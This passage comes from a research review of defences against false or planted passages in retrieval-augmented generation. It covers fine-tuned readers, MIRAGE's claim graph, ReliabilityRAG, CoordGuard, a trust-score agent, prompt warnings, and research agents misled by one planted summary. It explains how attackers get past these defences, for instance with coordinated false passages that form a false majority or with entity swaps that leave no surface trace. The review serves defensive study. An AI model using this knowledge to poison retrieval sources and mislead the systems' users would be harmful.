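| None | 43.8 / 41.8 | 32.8 / 30.4 | 9.0 / 8.9 |
| Answering from damaged sets | 42.7 / 41.5 | 39.9 / 37.1 | 30.3 / 21.6 |
| Detection, plus answering from original sets | 49.7 / 45.5 | 41.3 / 37.8 | 22.7 / 16.4 |
| Both tasks (RbFT) | 48.4 / 45.4 | 44.2 / 40.4 | 33.8 / 25.1 |

Removing detection from RbFT lowers scores by 3.3 to 5.7 points. For both readers, the drop is largest when no passage is false. A reader trained only to answer from damaged sets does slightly worse on sound passages than one with no training, presumably because it has learned to rely less on passages in general. Training it to label the passages as well seems to teach it when to rely on them.

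When every passage is false, however, most of the resistance comes from training on the answering task, which alone accounts for 21 of the 25 points that RbFT gains with Llama.

At τ = 0.4, the detection-only version achieves about three quarters of RbFT's gain, but this doesn't show that detection is responsible. The reader was also trained on ordinary question answering, and separating the two effects would require a version trained on that alone.

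Tu and colleagues don't report how accurately their system labels passages, though Hong and colleagues do. The RbFT reader may recognise false passages, or it may rely less on all passages, and its exact-match (EM) score is consistent with either explanation. Three printed examples of its attention weights slightly favour the second explanation, because the trained reader spreads its attention more evenly over the text.

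### When the reader can only use its memory

With five false passages, a reader does best to ignore them all and answer closed-book. Plain RAG with Llama scores 9.0 in this setting, compared with 26.5 for the same model without passages.

RbFT's score with five irrelevant passages is a fair estimate of what the trained reader knows without passages, because those passages contain nothing useful. The score is 28.2 with Llama and 21.4 with Qwen, a point or two above what the untrained models score without passages. So the training added little knowledge, but it stopped bad passages from making the reader do worse than it would with none.

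Surprisingly, RbFT does better with five counterfactual passages (33.8 and 25.1) than with five irrelevant ones. Tu and colleagues suggest that text on the right subject can activate the model's memory. The rewriting may also have left some right answers in place. Some questions offer only two candidates, such as which of two airports is closer to its city's business district. If the model detects that the passages falsely favour one, it can name the other without any knowledge of either. A careful attacker could avoid leaving the right answer in place, so it would be unwise to rely on this advantage.

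In one published example, the question is which Canadian city was home to the headquarters of the group that took over Roden Brothers in 1953. The untrained reader answers "Toronto" and the RbFT reader correctly answers "Montreal". But the two passages, labelled counterfactual, mention Toronto only as the place where Roden Brothers was founded. They name the buyer, Henry Birks and Sons, without giving its headquarters. The reader therefore had to recall where Birks was based and ignore the mention of Toronto, which is useful but is a different skill from rejecting a false statement.

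Astute RAG is more likely to work with a reader that knows more. Wang and colleagues tested Claude on questions that each came with five passages, none containing the answer. Plain RAG scored more than 50 points below Claude's closed-book score, while Astute RAG came close to it. However, these passages were unhelpful search results, not five passages supporting the same planted answer. Astute RAG stayed five to seven points below the closed-book score when the small readers were tested on Tu and colleagues' planted answers.

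Falling back on memory only helps when the reader remembers the correct answer. Even with RbFT, the Llama reader gets about two thirds of the questions wrong when all the passages are false, and its training may make this worse. Utility extraction trains the reader to give the correct answer even when the passages don't support it and the reader never knew it, which rewards guessing. One of the baselines in *Stable-RAG* (2026) instead trains the reader to reply "I don't know" when none of its documents contains the right answer. That avoids some wrong guesses but makes no use of what the reader remembers. *Resisting Contextual Interference in RAG via Parametric-Knowledge Reinforcement* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to reward a model for falling back on memory when the passages mislead it and for using them when they help. The difficulty is that the model has to tell whether the passages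 are misleading or helpful.

### A retrained reader or a separate detector?

Tu and colleagues did not test RbFT against a separate discriminator. The retrained reader takes less compute to run because it needs only one model and one call. It also doesn't depend on a separate verdict, which a reader can fail to use, as GPT-3.5 apparently sometimes did.

However, the same detector can flag passages for different readers, including those one cannot retrain, such as GPT-3.5. RbFT requires access to the reader's parameters, which rules out closed models unless their owner offers suitable fine-tuning, and it has to be repeated for each new reader.

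A detector also leaves a record of which passages it flagged, and its operator can adjust the threshold. An RbFT reader outputs only its answer. It could be prompted for its labels in a separate call, but that would reduce the saving, and the labels might not match what influenced the answer. *NOVA* (2026) trains on responses that assess the retrieved passages, after discarding responses with wrong assessments. Training on these assessments should make a reader's judgement easier to inspect.

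The case for retraining could weaken as readers improve. Ding and colleagues found that Fang and colleagues' method was about level with simple training on the top-ranked passage for Llama-2-7B (40.6 against 41.7), but clearly behind for Llama-3-8B (44.3 against 49.2). This is good evidence that stronger readers don't need elaborate training to cope with irrelevant text, but weak evidence about planted falsehoods, because the tests used ordinary search results without any. RbFT has results only for 3B readers, so how much it would help a much larger one is unknown.

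Both designs can fail on a kind of false passage that was missing from their training. *Stable-RAG* describes one response, in which an attacker model repeatedly challenges the answering model to teach it to tell useful documents from fabricated ones. A detector could train against an attacker in the same way.

Retraining also commits the model to one policy on when to trust a passage, which may not suit every use. *Accept or Repair* (2026) has the opposite goal of training a reader to follow its passage even when the passage contradicts what the reader learned earlier. It tests this on entity swaps and counts the swapped answer as correct, as Longpre and colleagues did. A company whose own documents are newer than the model would want that reader, whereas someone searching the open web would probably prefer one trained like RbFT. Both could use the same reader if they had a separate detector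 to switch on or off.

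## Checking passages against one another

The discriminator in FiD can't compare passages with one another. An RbFT reader can, but it outputs only its answer. Some newer systems check in a separate step whether the retrieved passages support or contradict one another.

### Support, contradiction or neither

The usual tool is a natural language inference (NLI) model. It takes two statements, a premise and a hypothesis, and estimates the probabilities that the premise supports the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither.

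The premise "Roy Raymond founded Victoria's Secret in San Francisco in 1977" supports "Roy Raymond founded Victoria's Secret", contradicts "Patrick Denham founded Victoria's Secret", and neither supports nor contradicts "Victoria's Secret sells perfume". The model can classify these pairs without having learned who founded the company, because it only has to judge how the sentences relate.

In *ReliabilityRAG*, a language model gives a short answer to the question from each passage separately, and an NLI model checks every pair of answers for contradictions. The system keeps the largest set of passages whose answers don't contradict each other, preferring higher-ranked passages in a tie, and the language model writes the final answer from those. Unlike a simple vote, this method doesn't depend on the answers having identical wording.

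If the NLI model never made mistakes, this method would recover exactly the unaltered passages whenever fewer than half were altered. The proof also assumes that the unaltered passages are relevant and agree with one another. Real NLI models make mistakes, and the one in *ReliabilityRAG* scores about 91% on a standard test and 70% on a test of deliberately difficult pairs.

### How MIRAGE compares sentences

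Eletter, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *MIRAGE*, deal with questions that need long answers, such as "Who was Alan Turing?". There is no single short answer to compare, so their system compares sentences from the passages:

1. Retrieve 20 passages and split them into sentences. Each sentence counts as a claim, and the system keeps at most 120 claims.
2. Pair claims from different passages if they share at least 62% of the words in the shorter one. This avoids over 95% of the possible comparisons but can miss a contradiction in different words.
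3. Run an NLI model on each pair. The support weight is 2 × (probability of support) − 1, or zero if that is negative, and the contradiction weight is the probability of contradiction. The larger weight decides how the two claims are linked.
4. For eight of the most relevant claims, search again with words such as "myth" and "correction" added, and record any contradiction with the passages found.
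5. Score every claim and remove those that conflict with the rest.
6. Decide whether the remaining claims are good enough to use.

The claims and their links form a graph, a set of points joined by lines. Each claim's score is

score = ln(1 + number of supporting claims) + 0.5 × trust in the website + 0.3 × relevance

Trust ranges from 0.2 for forums to 0.9 for Wikipedia, so it can change a score by at most 0.35. The first supporting claim adds 0.69, so agreement affects the score more than trust in the source does.

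MIRAGE then removes claims one at a time, as long as each removal increases

total = Σ scores of the kept claims + Σ (support weight − contradiction weight)

where the second sum runs over the links between kept claims. The last step is a gate with two conditions. Contradictions may make up at most 98% of the remaining links, and the claims must come from at least two websites. If both conditions hold, the language model receives the claims as a numbered list and must cite them. Otherwise it receives no passages and answers from memory.

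### Four passages on one question

Suppose a user asks who founded Victoria's Secret, and the retriever returns four equally relevant passages from different .com websites, each with one claim. MIRAGE gives .com websites a trust of 0.5, so every claim starts at 0.25 + 0.30 = 0.55. Suppose also that every link has a weight of 0.9.

| Passage | Claim | Supporting claims | Score | Change in total if removed |
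|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Roy Raymond founded it | 1 | 1.24 | −1.24 |
| 2 | Roy Raymond founded it | 1 | 1.24 | −1.24 |
| 3 | Patrick Denham founded it | 0 | 0.55 | +1.25 |
| 4 | It has stores in many cities | 0 | 0.55 | −0.55 |

Removing passage 3 subtracts its score of 0.55 from the total but eliminates two contradictions with a combined penalty of 1.8, so the total rises by 1.25. No other removal would raise the total. The remaining claims come from three websites and don't contradict each other, so the gate passes them to the language model, which can answer "Roy Raymond".

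Now suppose passages 2 and 4 also name Patrick Denham, so that three of the four passages are false. These three support one another and contradict passage 1. Removing passage 1 raises the total by 2.15, so MIRAGE drops the only true claim. The gate again finds three websites and no contradictions. The language model then receives "Patrick Denham" under the heading "Verified claims". Without the defence, its prompt would at least have included the right answer.

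MIRAGE can cope with a false majority, but only if the false passages disagree with one another. If the three false passages name three different founders, all four claims conflict, and MIRAGE removes claims until only one is left. That claim comes from a single website, so the gate blocks it and the language model answers from memory.

### Four kinds of edit

To test the system, Eletter and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini rewrite passages from web search results. Each rewrite had to keep 50 to 80% of the words, stay on the subject and introduce at least one checkable error. The edits are divided roughly equally among four kinds.

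| Kind | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unambiguous | A single fact | The International Criminal Court sits in Geneva, not The Hague |
| Conflicting | A key fact, to contradict the original | The United Nations Charter dates from 1950 in Los Angeles, not 1945 in San Francisco |
| Misleading | What the passage omits or emphasises | The hacker Kevin Mitnick's crimes become "minor offenses" |
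| Fabricated | An invented detail | The America's Cup trophy is known as the Silver Cup |

These kinds cover much more than entity swaps, though they overlap. The misleading passage on Mitnick also shortens his prison term from five years to three, which an NLI model could flag as a contradiction. A passage that misled only by leaving something out would be harder to catch. Eletter and colleagues don't report results for each kind, so it is unclear how well MIRAGE handles the subtler ones.

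The prompt covers one passage at a time, so nothing makes the false details in different passages consistent with one another. This favours a method that looks for contradictions.

### Results on clean, mixed and fully altered sets

The test used 766 questions from four datasets. For each question, the language model received 20 clean passages, a mixed set with ten altered, or a set with all 20 altered. The measure, VeriScore F1, splits each answer into claims and checks them against separate web searches. An answer scores well if most of its claims are supported and it contains enough supported claims. Each cell gives the average score across the datasets, first for undefended RAG and then for MIRAGE.

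| Reader | No passages | Clean | Mixed | Fully altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 75.9 | 85.3 / 87.6 | 53.9 / 83.4 | 39.9 / 78.0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 70.3 | 82.7 / 83.6 | 54.4 / 80.5 | 37.7 / 73.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 68.6 | 70.6 / 76.4 | 41.7 / 71.9 | 25.1 / 70.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 69.7 | 82.2 / 84.1 | 45.1 / 74.9 | 32.7 / 72.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 69.8 | 72.1 / 78.5 | 46.6 / 75.0 | 30.9 / 71.4 |

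With altered passages, every undefended reader scores well below what it achieves without passages. MIRAGE recovers most of the loss.

On the fully altered sets, the gate blocked everything, so the language model answered every question from memory. MIRAGE scores about two to three points higher than the model does without passages. Eletter and colleagues point out that MIRAGE's fallback prompt also includes instructions to avoid speculation and state uncertainty. The extra points therefore come from the more cautious prompt rather than from evidence.

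The mixed sets are a better test of the graph. The gate let through 48.6% of them, compared with 87.2% of the clean sets. GPT-4o-mini scored 83.4 overall on the mixed sets. If it scored 78 on the blocked questions, as it does when all the evidence is altered, it must have averaged about 89 on the others. The same calculation for the clean sets also gives about 89. This is a good result for half-altered evidence, although the questions that pass the gate may be easier.

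Eletter and colleagues tested ten other defences on the same passages. With GPT-4o-mini, the best on average was Astute RAG, which scored 70.2 on mixed sets and 64.9 on fully altered ones. RobustRAG scored 49.8 and 29.2, both lower than the scores with no defence. It was designed for cases where few passages are false, and its keyword voting suits short answers better than long ones. On every dataset, GPT-4o-mini without retrieval did at least as well as all ten defences, which made it the best alternative to MIRAGE in this test.

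### What makes the gate close?

GPT-4o-mini's results on fully altered sets depended more on the gate's two-website condition than on its limit on contradictions. Removing the contradiction limit lowered the model's average on these sets from 78.0 to 74.2, while removing the two-website condition lowered it to 57.3. The contradiction limit, set at 98%, is very loose, since it allows 49 contradictions for every supporting link.

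This is puzzling because the altered passages are rewrites of pages from the same websites as the clean ones. Removing claims doesn't seem to explain it either. In a sample of 30 questions, MIRAGE kept an average of 41 of 51 claims from fully altered sets, and that many claims would probably come from more than one website.

A possible explanation is that the rewritten passages lost their web addresses. MIRAGE assigns every passage without an address to a single website called "unknown", so a fully altered set would fail the condition whatever its content. However, this wouldn't explain why the gate also blocks half of the mixed sets, which contain ten clean passages. The paper doesn't settle this, so until someone repeats the test with addresses attached to all passages, the perfect blocking rate is weak evidence that the gate detects falsehood.

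Two people checked 150 pairs of claims, and the NLI model's labels matched their combined judgement on 91%. However, the model recognised only 71% of the pairs in which they judged that one claim didn't support the other, and these pairs matter most for finding false text.

### When false passages agree

In *Consistency Is the Attack Surface*, Li, Guo and Xu (2026) tested what happens when several false passages support the same wrong answer. For each question from Natural Questions, they added three such passages to the candidates for retrieval and gave the reader model the top five. They ran RobustRAG and ReliabilityRAG, which behaved identically on short answers in this test.

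With a defence, the reader gave the planted answer 22.8% of the time when one of the five passages was false, 51.9% when two were, and 59.1% when three were. Without a defence, the figures were 48.4%, 54.3% and 57.8% in a related test on a different selection of questions. The defences thus roughly halve the damage from a single false passage but hardly help against two or three.

Two altered passages out of five are a minority, but the guarantee for perfect NLI also assumes that the three unaltered passages agree. In practice, some of those three lack the answer or lead the model to different answers, and two altered passages that agree can then form the largest consistent group.

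A small amount of false text can produce a false majority. When Li and colleagues added their three false passages directly to the 50 candidates for a question, all three reached the top five for 53% of questions. When the passages first had to be retrieved from the whole collection, three or more false ones reached the top five for 20% of questions.

CoordGuard treats agreement between passages as a sign that they may have been planted. It looks for a group of passages that closely resemble both one another and the question, and removes the whole group. This cut the rate of planted answers from 57.6% to 16.7%. However, genuine passages about the same fact also resemble one another, and accuracy when no false passages were present fell from 32.8% to 19.2%. A version that removes only groups of unusually similar passages kept accuracy at 31.5%, but the rate of planted answers was 33.1%.

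Li and colleagues acknowledge that their method detects coordination rather than falsehood. MIRAGE has the opposite weakness, and Eletter and colleagues list coordinated misinformation among its limitations. Agreement is good evidence only when the sources are independent, and neither system can determine from the text alone whether they are. RA-RAG's estimates of source reliability have a similar problem.

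### One trust score for passages and answer

Giri, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy RAG*, combine comparison with other signs of tampering. Their agent computes a Trust Index between 0 and 1 for each question and flags the result if the index is below a threshold, 0.5 by default:

T = 0.40 × F + 0.35 × C + 0.25 × (1 − P)

F measures how strongly the passages support the language model's answer, according to an NLI model. C measures how well the passages agree. P estimates the probability that they contain planted text. It draws on five signals: phrases typical of planted instructions, odd formatting, contradictions within a passage, contradictions between passages, and passages unlike the rest.

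P alone can lower the index by at most 0.25, so the agent applies a further reduction of up to 40% when P exceeds 0.70. With P at 0.9, for example, an index of 0.59 drops to 0.43, which is below the threshold.

One weakness is that F measures agreement with the passages, not truth. If the model copies a false statement from a passage, the passage supports the answer and F rises. For passages with entity swaps, P averaged about 0.32. If F were 0.9 and C were 0.8, the index would be 0.81, and the agent would pass the false answer.

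The main test used TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, with Llama 3.3 70B as the reader. Each run had 100 samples, 15 of them altered.

| Alteration | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Planted instruction | 94% | 100% |
| Added contradiction | 89% | 53% |
| Misleading qualifiers | 100% | 20% |
| Entity swap | – | 0% |
| Mixture of all four | 100% | 40% |

The agent found every planted instruction but no entity swaps, while the FiD discriminator's recall on entity swaps was 62 to 69%. Differences between the datasets are unlikely to explain so large a gap. Giri and colleagues attribute it to the lack of surface traces in a swapped passage.

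The test collection probably contributed too, because it has one document per question. The other retrieved passages are about other questions and usually contain nothing that contradicts a swapped fact. In a smaller test on 40 rules for secure programming, which overlap more, recall on entity swaps rose to 58%, though precision was only 29%.

Comparing the passages with the answer contributed little to detection in the main test. With F and C alone, the agent caught two of the 15 altered samples in the mixture. With P alone, it caught eight and raised two false alarms. With the full index, it caught six and raised no false alarms.

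### A different threshold for each model

The agent's AUROC, which doesn't depend on the threshold, was 0.81 with Llama 3.3 70B, 0.79 with Mistral 7B and 0.73 with Qwen 3.5 35B.

The right threshold varies much more between models. Qwen tends to hedge, and the NLI model finds less support for a hedged answer, so even Qwen's correct answers get a low index. At a threshold of 0.5, the agent flagged more than 20 of Qwen's 85 clean samples. Giri and colleagues then set a threshold for each model from a separate set of clean samples, which gave 0.71 for Llama, 0.58 for Mistral and 0.43 for Qwen.

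Recalibration raised Qwen's accuracy from 65.5% to 74.5% but lowered its recall from 53% to 40%. Mistral's accuracy fell from 79.3% to 74.1%, while its recall rose from 40% to 53%. Recalibration therefore makes the thresholds comparable but doesn't remove the trade-off between missed alterations and false alarms.

The agent did worse on FEVER, a fact-checking dataset. Its accuracy was 73%, whereas labelling every sample clean would have scored 85%. The average index was only 0.035 higher for clean samples than for altered ones, compared with 0.225 on TruthfulQA. Giri and colleagues conclude that a new dataset needs its own calibration, but with such a small gap, a new threshold alone may not help much.

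All these figures measure only detection. Giri and colleagues didn't test how often the language model repeated a false statement, or whether flagging it improved the answer.

### Comparison or a trained classifier?

Neither MIRAGE nor the Trust Index agent needs labeled alterations for training, so in principle both can catch kinds of false passages that nobody anticipated. The FiD discriminator, by contrast, was trained on swaps and did not generalize well to rewrites. But both MIRAGE and the agent have settings to adjust, which reduces their advantage. Eletter and colleagues chose MIRAGE's thresholds using a fifth of the questions from the same four datasets, and the agent's signals include phrases typical of known attacks.

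Comparison also requires some accurate passages. A classifier that judges each passage separately can flag the only passage about an obscure fact, or all five passages when all are false. MIRAGE can block a lone source only because it is alone, whether or not it is true. Its gate also blocked about one in eight clean sets, which matters most when the language model never learned the subject of the question.

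The same dependence affects facts that have changed. Comparison doesn't rely on stored knowledge, so a new fact passes easily if several current pages report it. But if most of the retrieved pages are outdated, they will support one another and contradict the update, which MIRAGE may then remove, as it removed Roy Raymond in the example.

People who write false text can adapt to either kind of filter. When Li and colleagues simulated this against CoordGuard, the share of planted answers rose from 18.0% to 21.9%.

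Comparing passages is also slower. The FiD discriminator adds one small layer to an encoder that has to read the passages anyway. MIRAGE ran an average of 55 to 128 NLI comparisons between claims per question, plus 24 for the second search, though it calls the language model only once. *ReliabilityRAG* calls the language model once for each passage and again for the final answer. The Trust Index agent took an extra 14.7 seconds per question on an ordinary processor, about 17 times the time plain RAG takes. Giri and colleagues expect a graphics processor to reduce this to under two seconds, but for now they recommend the agent for checks that can run in the background.

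## How recent models handle misleading passages when only prompted

Hong and colleagues' comparison favoured the discriminator partly because GPT-3.5, a model from 2022, flagged altered passages hardly better than chance. If newer models do much better with a prompt alone, a separate discriminator adds less. But a newer model could still fail to recognise a false passage, or recognise it and give the false answer anyway. A warning in the prompt could also make the model reject true passages that contradict what it learned in training.

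Without a warning, newer models are still easy to mislead, as GPT-5-mini, from 2025, was in Eletter and colleagues' test of MIRAGE.

### Losing answers the model already had

Yigit-Sert (2026), in *Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval*, measured how often retrieved passages make a model stop answering a question correctly when it could do so without them. The study tested GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B, both from 2024. Without passages, GPT-4o answered 74 of 100 questions about common misconceptions and similar facts correctly, and Llama answered 49 correctly.

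Each question then came with three passages. Yigit-Sert found true ones by searching Wikipedia for the question together with its correct answer. For the false ones, Llama-3.1-8B was given the question and the correct answer and wrote a confident, encyclopedia-like explanation that contradicted the answer. Every prompt included an instruction to choose the most reliable information if passages conflict, so the experiment can't show the effect of that instruction.

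| Passages | Known answers lost, GPT-4o | Known answers lost, Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Three true | 37.8% | 41.7% |
| Two true, one false | 41.9% | 47.9% |
| One true, two false | 45.9% | 58.3% |
| Three false | 56.8% | 56.3% |

Accuracy over all 100 questions also fell as false passages replaced true ones, gradually for GPT-4o and more sharply for Llama.

The top row is the strangest, because GPT-4o lost 28 of its 74 known answers without any false passage. Yigit-Sert suggests that the automatically retrieved passages were noisy or incomplete. Yigit-Sert's confidence ratings, which score the wording of each answer from 0 (hedged) to 2 (assertive), support this. GPT-4o's wrong answers averaged 1.6 points higher with three false passages than with three true ones. Since the scale stops at 2, the wrong answers with true passages averaged at most about 0.4, so at least 17 of the 28 were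 hedged. GPT-4o may often have replied that the passages didn't settle the question, which the grading rules count as wrong.

With three false passages, most errors were confident assertions. The table therefore understates the harm, because a confident false answer, unlike a hedged one, gives the user no warning.

### What a warning adds

Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?*, compared several prompts on Gemini 2.5 Flash, a 2025 model. They used 2,250 questions from Natural Questions, HotpotQA and FEVER, and had Gemini itself alter the passages in four ways. Besides the plain prompt, they tried an instruction to use the passages but override them where they conflict with established facts. They also tried a longer prompt with five steps:

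1. Give the answer that the passages imply.
2. Give the answer the model would have given from its own knowledge.
3. Compare the two.
4. If they differ, find the claim responsible and check whether it violates established history or science.
5. Resolve the conflict and answer.

The table gives Gemini's accuracy with altered passages.

| Prompt | Entity swap | Logical contradiction | Changed time | Distracting evidence | Average |
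|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-book | 43.7 | 40.7 | 50.0 | 44.4 | 44.7 |
| Plain | 58.4 | 56.0 | 68.8 | 68.8 | 63.0 |
| Instruction | 79.3 | 75.4 | 70.0 | 69.2 | 73.5 |
| Five steps | 88.0 | 83.2 | 71.3 | 69.9 | 78.1 |

The instruction alone adds 21 points on entity swaps, whereas Hong and colleagues' instruction never added more than four points for GPT-3.5 on swapped passages. This is the best evidence that an instruction-only defence has become worth using, but the instruction adds almost nothing against changed times or distracting evidence.

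The scores on swaps warrant some caution. Gemini answered only 43.7% of the questions correctly closed-book, so it must have found many of the right answers in the altered passages to reach 88.0%. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the alterations often left the answer recoverable, and that their string matching may credit partial or hedged answers. Gains would probably be smaller if the swaps removed every trace of the right answer.

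The gains from the five steps were also much smaller on other models. Claude Haiku 4.5 rose from 79.0 with the plain prompt to 81.2 with the five steps, Sonnet 4.6 from 76.0 to 80.6, and Opus 4.6 from 79.4 to 82.0. They started with higher scores, perhaps because alterations written by Gemini mislead Gemini most. Chen and colleagues did not run the shorter instruction on Claude.

A warning's effect depends heavily on the model. In *Exploring the Impact of Instruction-Tuning on LLM's Susceptibility to Misinformation*, Han, Jang and colleagues (2025) gave models multiple-choice questions with a document that argued for a wrong option. They then added a sentence to the system prompt (the general instructions that precede a conversation) telling the model to rely on its own knowledge if the document appeared to contain incorrect information.

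On Natural Questions, the warning reduced GPT-4o's rate of adopting the false answer by 69.1% and GPT-4o mini's by 20.1%. The paper describes these figures both as percentage points and as relative changes, but the effect on GPT-4o is large either way. Four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters hardly changed. Han and colleagues suggest that the two OpenAI models follow system prompts more strictly.

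This test favours the warning because it counts only questions the model had answered correctly without documents, and every document is false. A model that ignored all documents would get a perfect score.

### Noticing a problem and answering anyway

*Faithfulness vs. Safety* tests whether models question evidence that is plainly absurd. Its researchers took clinical questions with reports of real trials and replaced the treatment, in the question and all the evidence, with a made-up word, an unrelated medical treatment, an everyday object such as a bowling ball, or a toxic substance such as mustard gas. The reports still agreed with one another, so a model could detect the change only from its own knowledge.

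Nine models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini, received a prompt that encouraged scepticism, and they could answer "Uncertain". On average, each model chose this answer at most 13 percentage points more often for the altered evidence than for the original. Neither larger models nor those trained to reason step by step were more sensitive to the alterations.

The models' written reasoning shows that they sometimes noticed a problem and explained it away. For example, one response assumed that a SIM card used as a treatment was some flat, possibly absorbable material. However, the questions ask what follows "given these studies", so a model that reports the studies' results is arguably doing as asked.

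The researchers also gave the flags from their prompted detector, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to two small 2024 models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Both models mentioned more often that the evidence was implausible and expressed slightly more uncertainty, but they still tended to follow it. A better detector would not have helped much if the models made so little use of its flags.

A model's ability to identify false statements is also a poor predictor of how it will answer users' questions that contain them. In *How to Protect Yourself from 5G Radiation?* (2025), models that correctly judged a claim false when asked about it directly did not necessarily respond correctly to a question that assumed it was true. *Unraveling Misinformation Propagation in LLM Reasoning* (2025) found that models struggled to correct misinformation even when they knew the facts and were explicitly told to correct it. Fine-tuning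 them to make corrections early in their reasoning worked much better.

### One false summary among true records

The largest losses occur in research agents, which are models that search repeatedly, read what they find and decide when to stop. *DRNOISE* (2026) tests them on 100 tasks, each in two versions. In the clean version, no document states the answer, but two separate chains of records each contain enough information to work it out. The noisy version adds one ordinary-looking document that states a wrong answer.

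In one task, the agent has to identify which supplier had a current safety certificate on 31 March 2024 and delivered all three of its March shipments on time. It must combine a supplier directory, certificate dates and delivery records to reach the answer, Brindle Components. The added document is a short trade review that names Orison Fabrication.

The clean and noisy versions of a task differ in only one document, so a model that solves the clean version but gives the planted answer in the noisy one can do the task itself. The next table gives averages over three runs. The last column shows how often the model gave the planted answer in the noisy version, counting only tasks it solved in the clean version.

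| Model | Clean accuracy | Noisy accuracy | Switched to planted answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96.3% | 26.0% | 72.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 88.7% | 1.0% | 98.1% |
| MiMo v2.5 | 82.0% | 1.0% | 96.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.7% | 15.7% | 80.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 13.0% | 5.7% | 61.3% |

A single document lowers the accuracy of the first four models by 66 to 88 points. Qwen3-32B's accuracy falls by only seven points, but it was already low without the document.

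GPT-5.4 can usually reject the false summary when it has all the evidence. Given every relevant record in the prompt, it answered all 100 tasks correctly without the summary and 91 with it. When it had to search for the records, it answered only 12 correctly in one run with the summary. It averaged 4.5 searches per task, compared with 7.1 without the summary, and retrieved a complete chain of records in 16 tasks instead of 45. Apparently it often stops searching once it finds something that resembles an answer. But in two of three runs that the researchers examined closely, the agent gave the planted answer after retrieving records that refuted it, so stopping early doesn't explain every failure.

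The test deliberately makes the false answer easier to reach, since a single sentence states it while the true answer has to be derived in several steps. When the researchers replaced one chain with a report that stated the right answer, GPT-5.4's noisy accuracy rose from 12% to 63%. Ordinary factual questions are closer to this second condition, so the drops in the table probably overstate the danger for them.

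The researchers also tried three additions to GPT-5.4's prompt:

- A general request to verify the answer against the retrieved documents and keep searching raised noisy accuracy from 12% to 28%.
- A warning that some summaries may state an answer directly, with an instruction to check them against the underlying records, raised it to 67%.
- A rule that the agent must cite at least two independent records raised it to 64%. This prompt also warned against relying on a summary.

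The last two additions describe the kind of document the researchers planted, so they don't show what a defender could achieve without knowing the attack. The general request is a fairer test of an instruction-only defence. With it, GPT-5.4 still gave the planted answer on 69.1% of the tasks it had solved in the clean version, down from 84.0%.

Presenting the false claim as a hedged post on an anonymous forum helped about twice as much, lowering this figure to 54.3%. Presenting the claim as an official audit report left the figure almost unchanged at 82.7%. The source evidently affects GPT-5.4's answers, but not enough to prevent most of the errors.

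### Confidence that stays high

If models became less confident when their passages conflicted, users would at least have a warning. *NOVA* tests this with four open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, from 2024 and early 2025, which state a confidence from 0 to 100% with each answer. The measure is expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts the answers into ten groups by stated confidence and compares each group's average confidence with the share of its answers that are right:

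ECE = Σ (answers in group / all answers) × |accuracy − average confidence|

With ordinary passages retrieved from Wikipedia, the models' average expected calibration error (ECE) ranged from 0.41 to 0.58, meaning that their stated confidence was off by 41 to 58 percentage points on average.

In a controlled test, two of the models received either one passage containing the right answer or that passage plus two counterfactual ones written by Gemini 2.5 Pro. The false passages raised the expected calibration error (ECE) of Llama-3.1-8B by 31.6% and that of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B by 35.1%, apparently in absolute terms. Average confidence barely changed, so nearly all of the increase must come from the models giving more wrong answers at about the same confidence.

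The researchers then wrote three rules for how a model should handle retrieved passages. If any passage is false, the model should give the same answer and confidence as it would closed-book. It should ignore irrelevant passages, and if no passage helps, it should also answer closed-book. To teach these rules, they fine-tuned each model on about 2,000 of its own responses, chosen for correct judgements of the passages and for confidence that best matched whether the answer was correct.

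The baseline puts the rules in the prompt without any training. Each cell gives the average ECE (lower is better), followed by the AUROC, which here is the probability that a right answer has a higher stated confidence than a wrong one.

| Model | Plain prompt | Rules in the prompt | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.411 / 0.605 | 0.314 / 0.667 | 0.266 / 0.751 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.366 / 0.730 | 0.323 / 0.697 | 0.264 / 0.768 |
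| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.407 / 0.657 | 0.373 / 0.615 | 0.311 / 0.679 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.437 / 0.654 | 0.388 / 0.571 | 0.344 / 0.723 |

The rules in the prompt reduce ECE about half as much as training does. But they lower the AUROC of three of the four models, so these models' confidence becomes a worse guide to which answers are right. These models probably become less confident in all their answers, which reduces ECE in an overconfident model even if it judges the passages no better. Training improves both measures for every model.

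After fine-tuning, all four models still have an average expected calibration error (ECE) above 0.25, which the paper describes as unsatisfactory. Accuracy held steady or improved for three of them. The researchers didn't test the largest models, which may behave differently.

### True passages that contradict memory

Many of these defences tell the model to fall back on its memory, which causes errors when that memory is out of date. None of these experiments directly measures how often a warning makes a model reject a true passage that contradicts its memory.

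The closest evidence comes from Chen and colleagues' clean passages, on which Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 84.9% with the plain prompt and only 67.2% with the five steps. Without a passage, it answered fewer than half of the questions correctly, so a true passage must often have contradicted the answer it recalled. In the fourth step, the model checks the passage against "established" facts, and a model that recalls the wrong answer can easily judge a true passage to be false.

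Some of the loss may come from the format instead. A dummy prompt with five empty steps, such as restating the question, scored 40.1% on altered passages, compared with 63.0% for the plain prompt. Chen and colleagues note that badly formatted output could explain part of that drop.

The five steps lower accuracy by 17.7 points on clean passages and raise it by 15.1 on altered ones. They therefore improve overall accuracy only if more than about 54% of questions come with altered passages, and very few systems face a share close to that.

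Chen and colleagues also tested using the five steps only when a passage looked wrong. They had Gemini rate how strongly each passage contradicted its own answer, and applied the steps to the 30% of altered cases with the highest ratings. Accuracy was 68.5%, one point higher than they would expect from choosing 30% of the cases at random. The prompted model was therefore of little use for deciding when to apply the steps, which a trained discriminator would be used to do.

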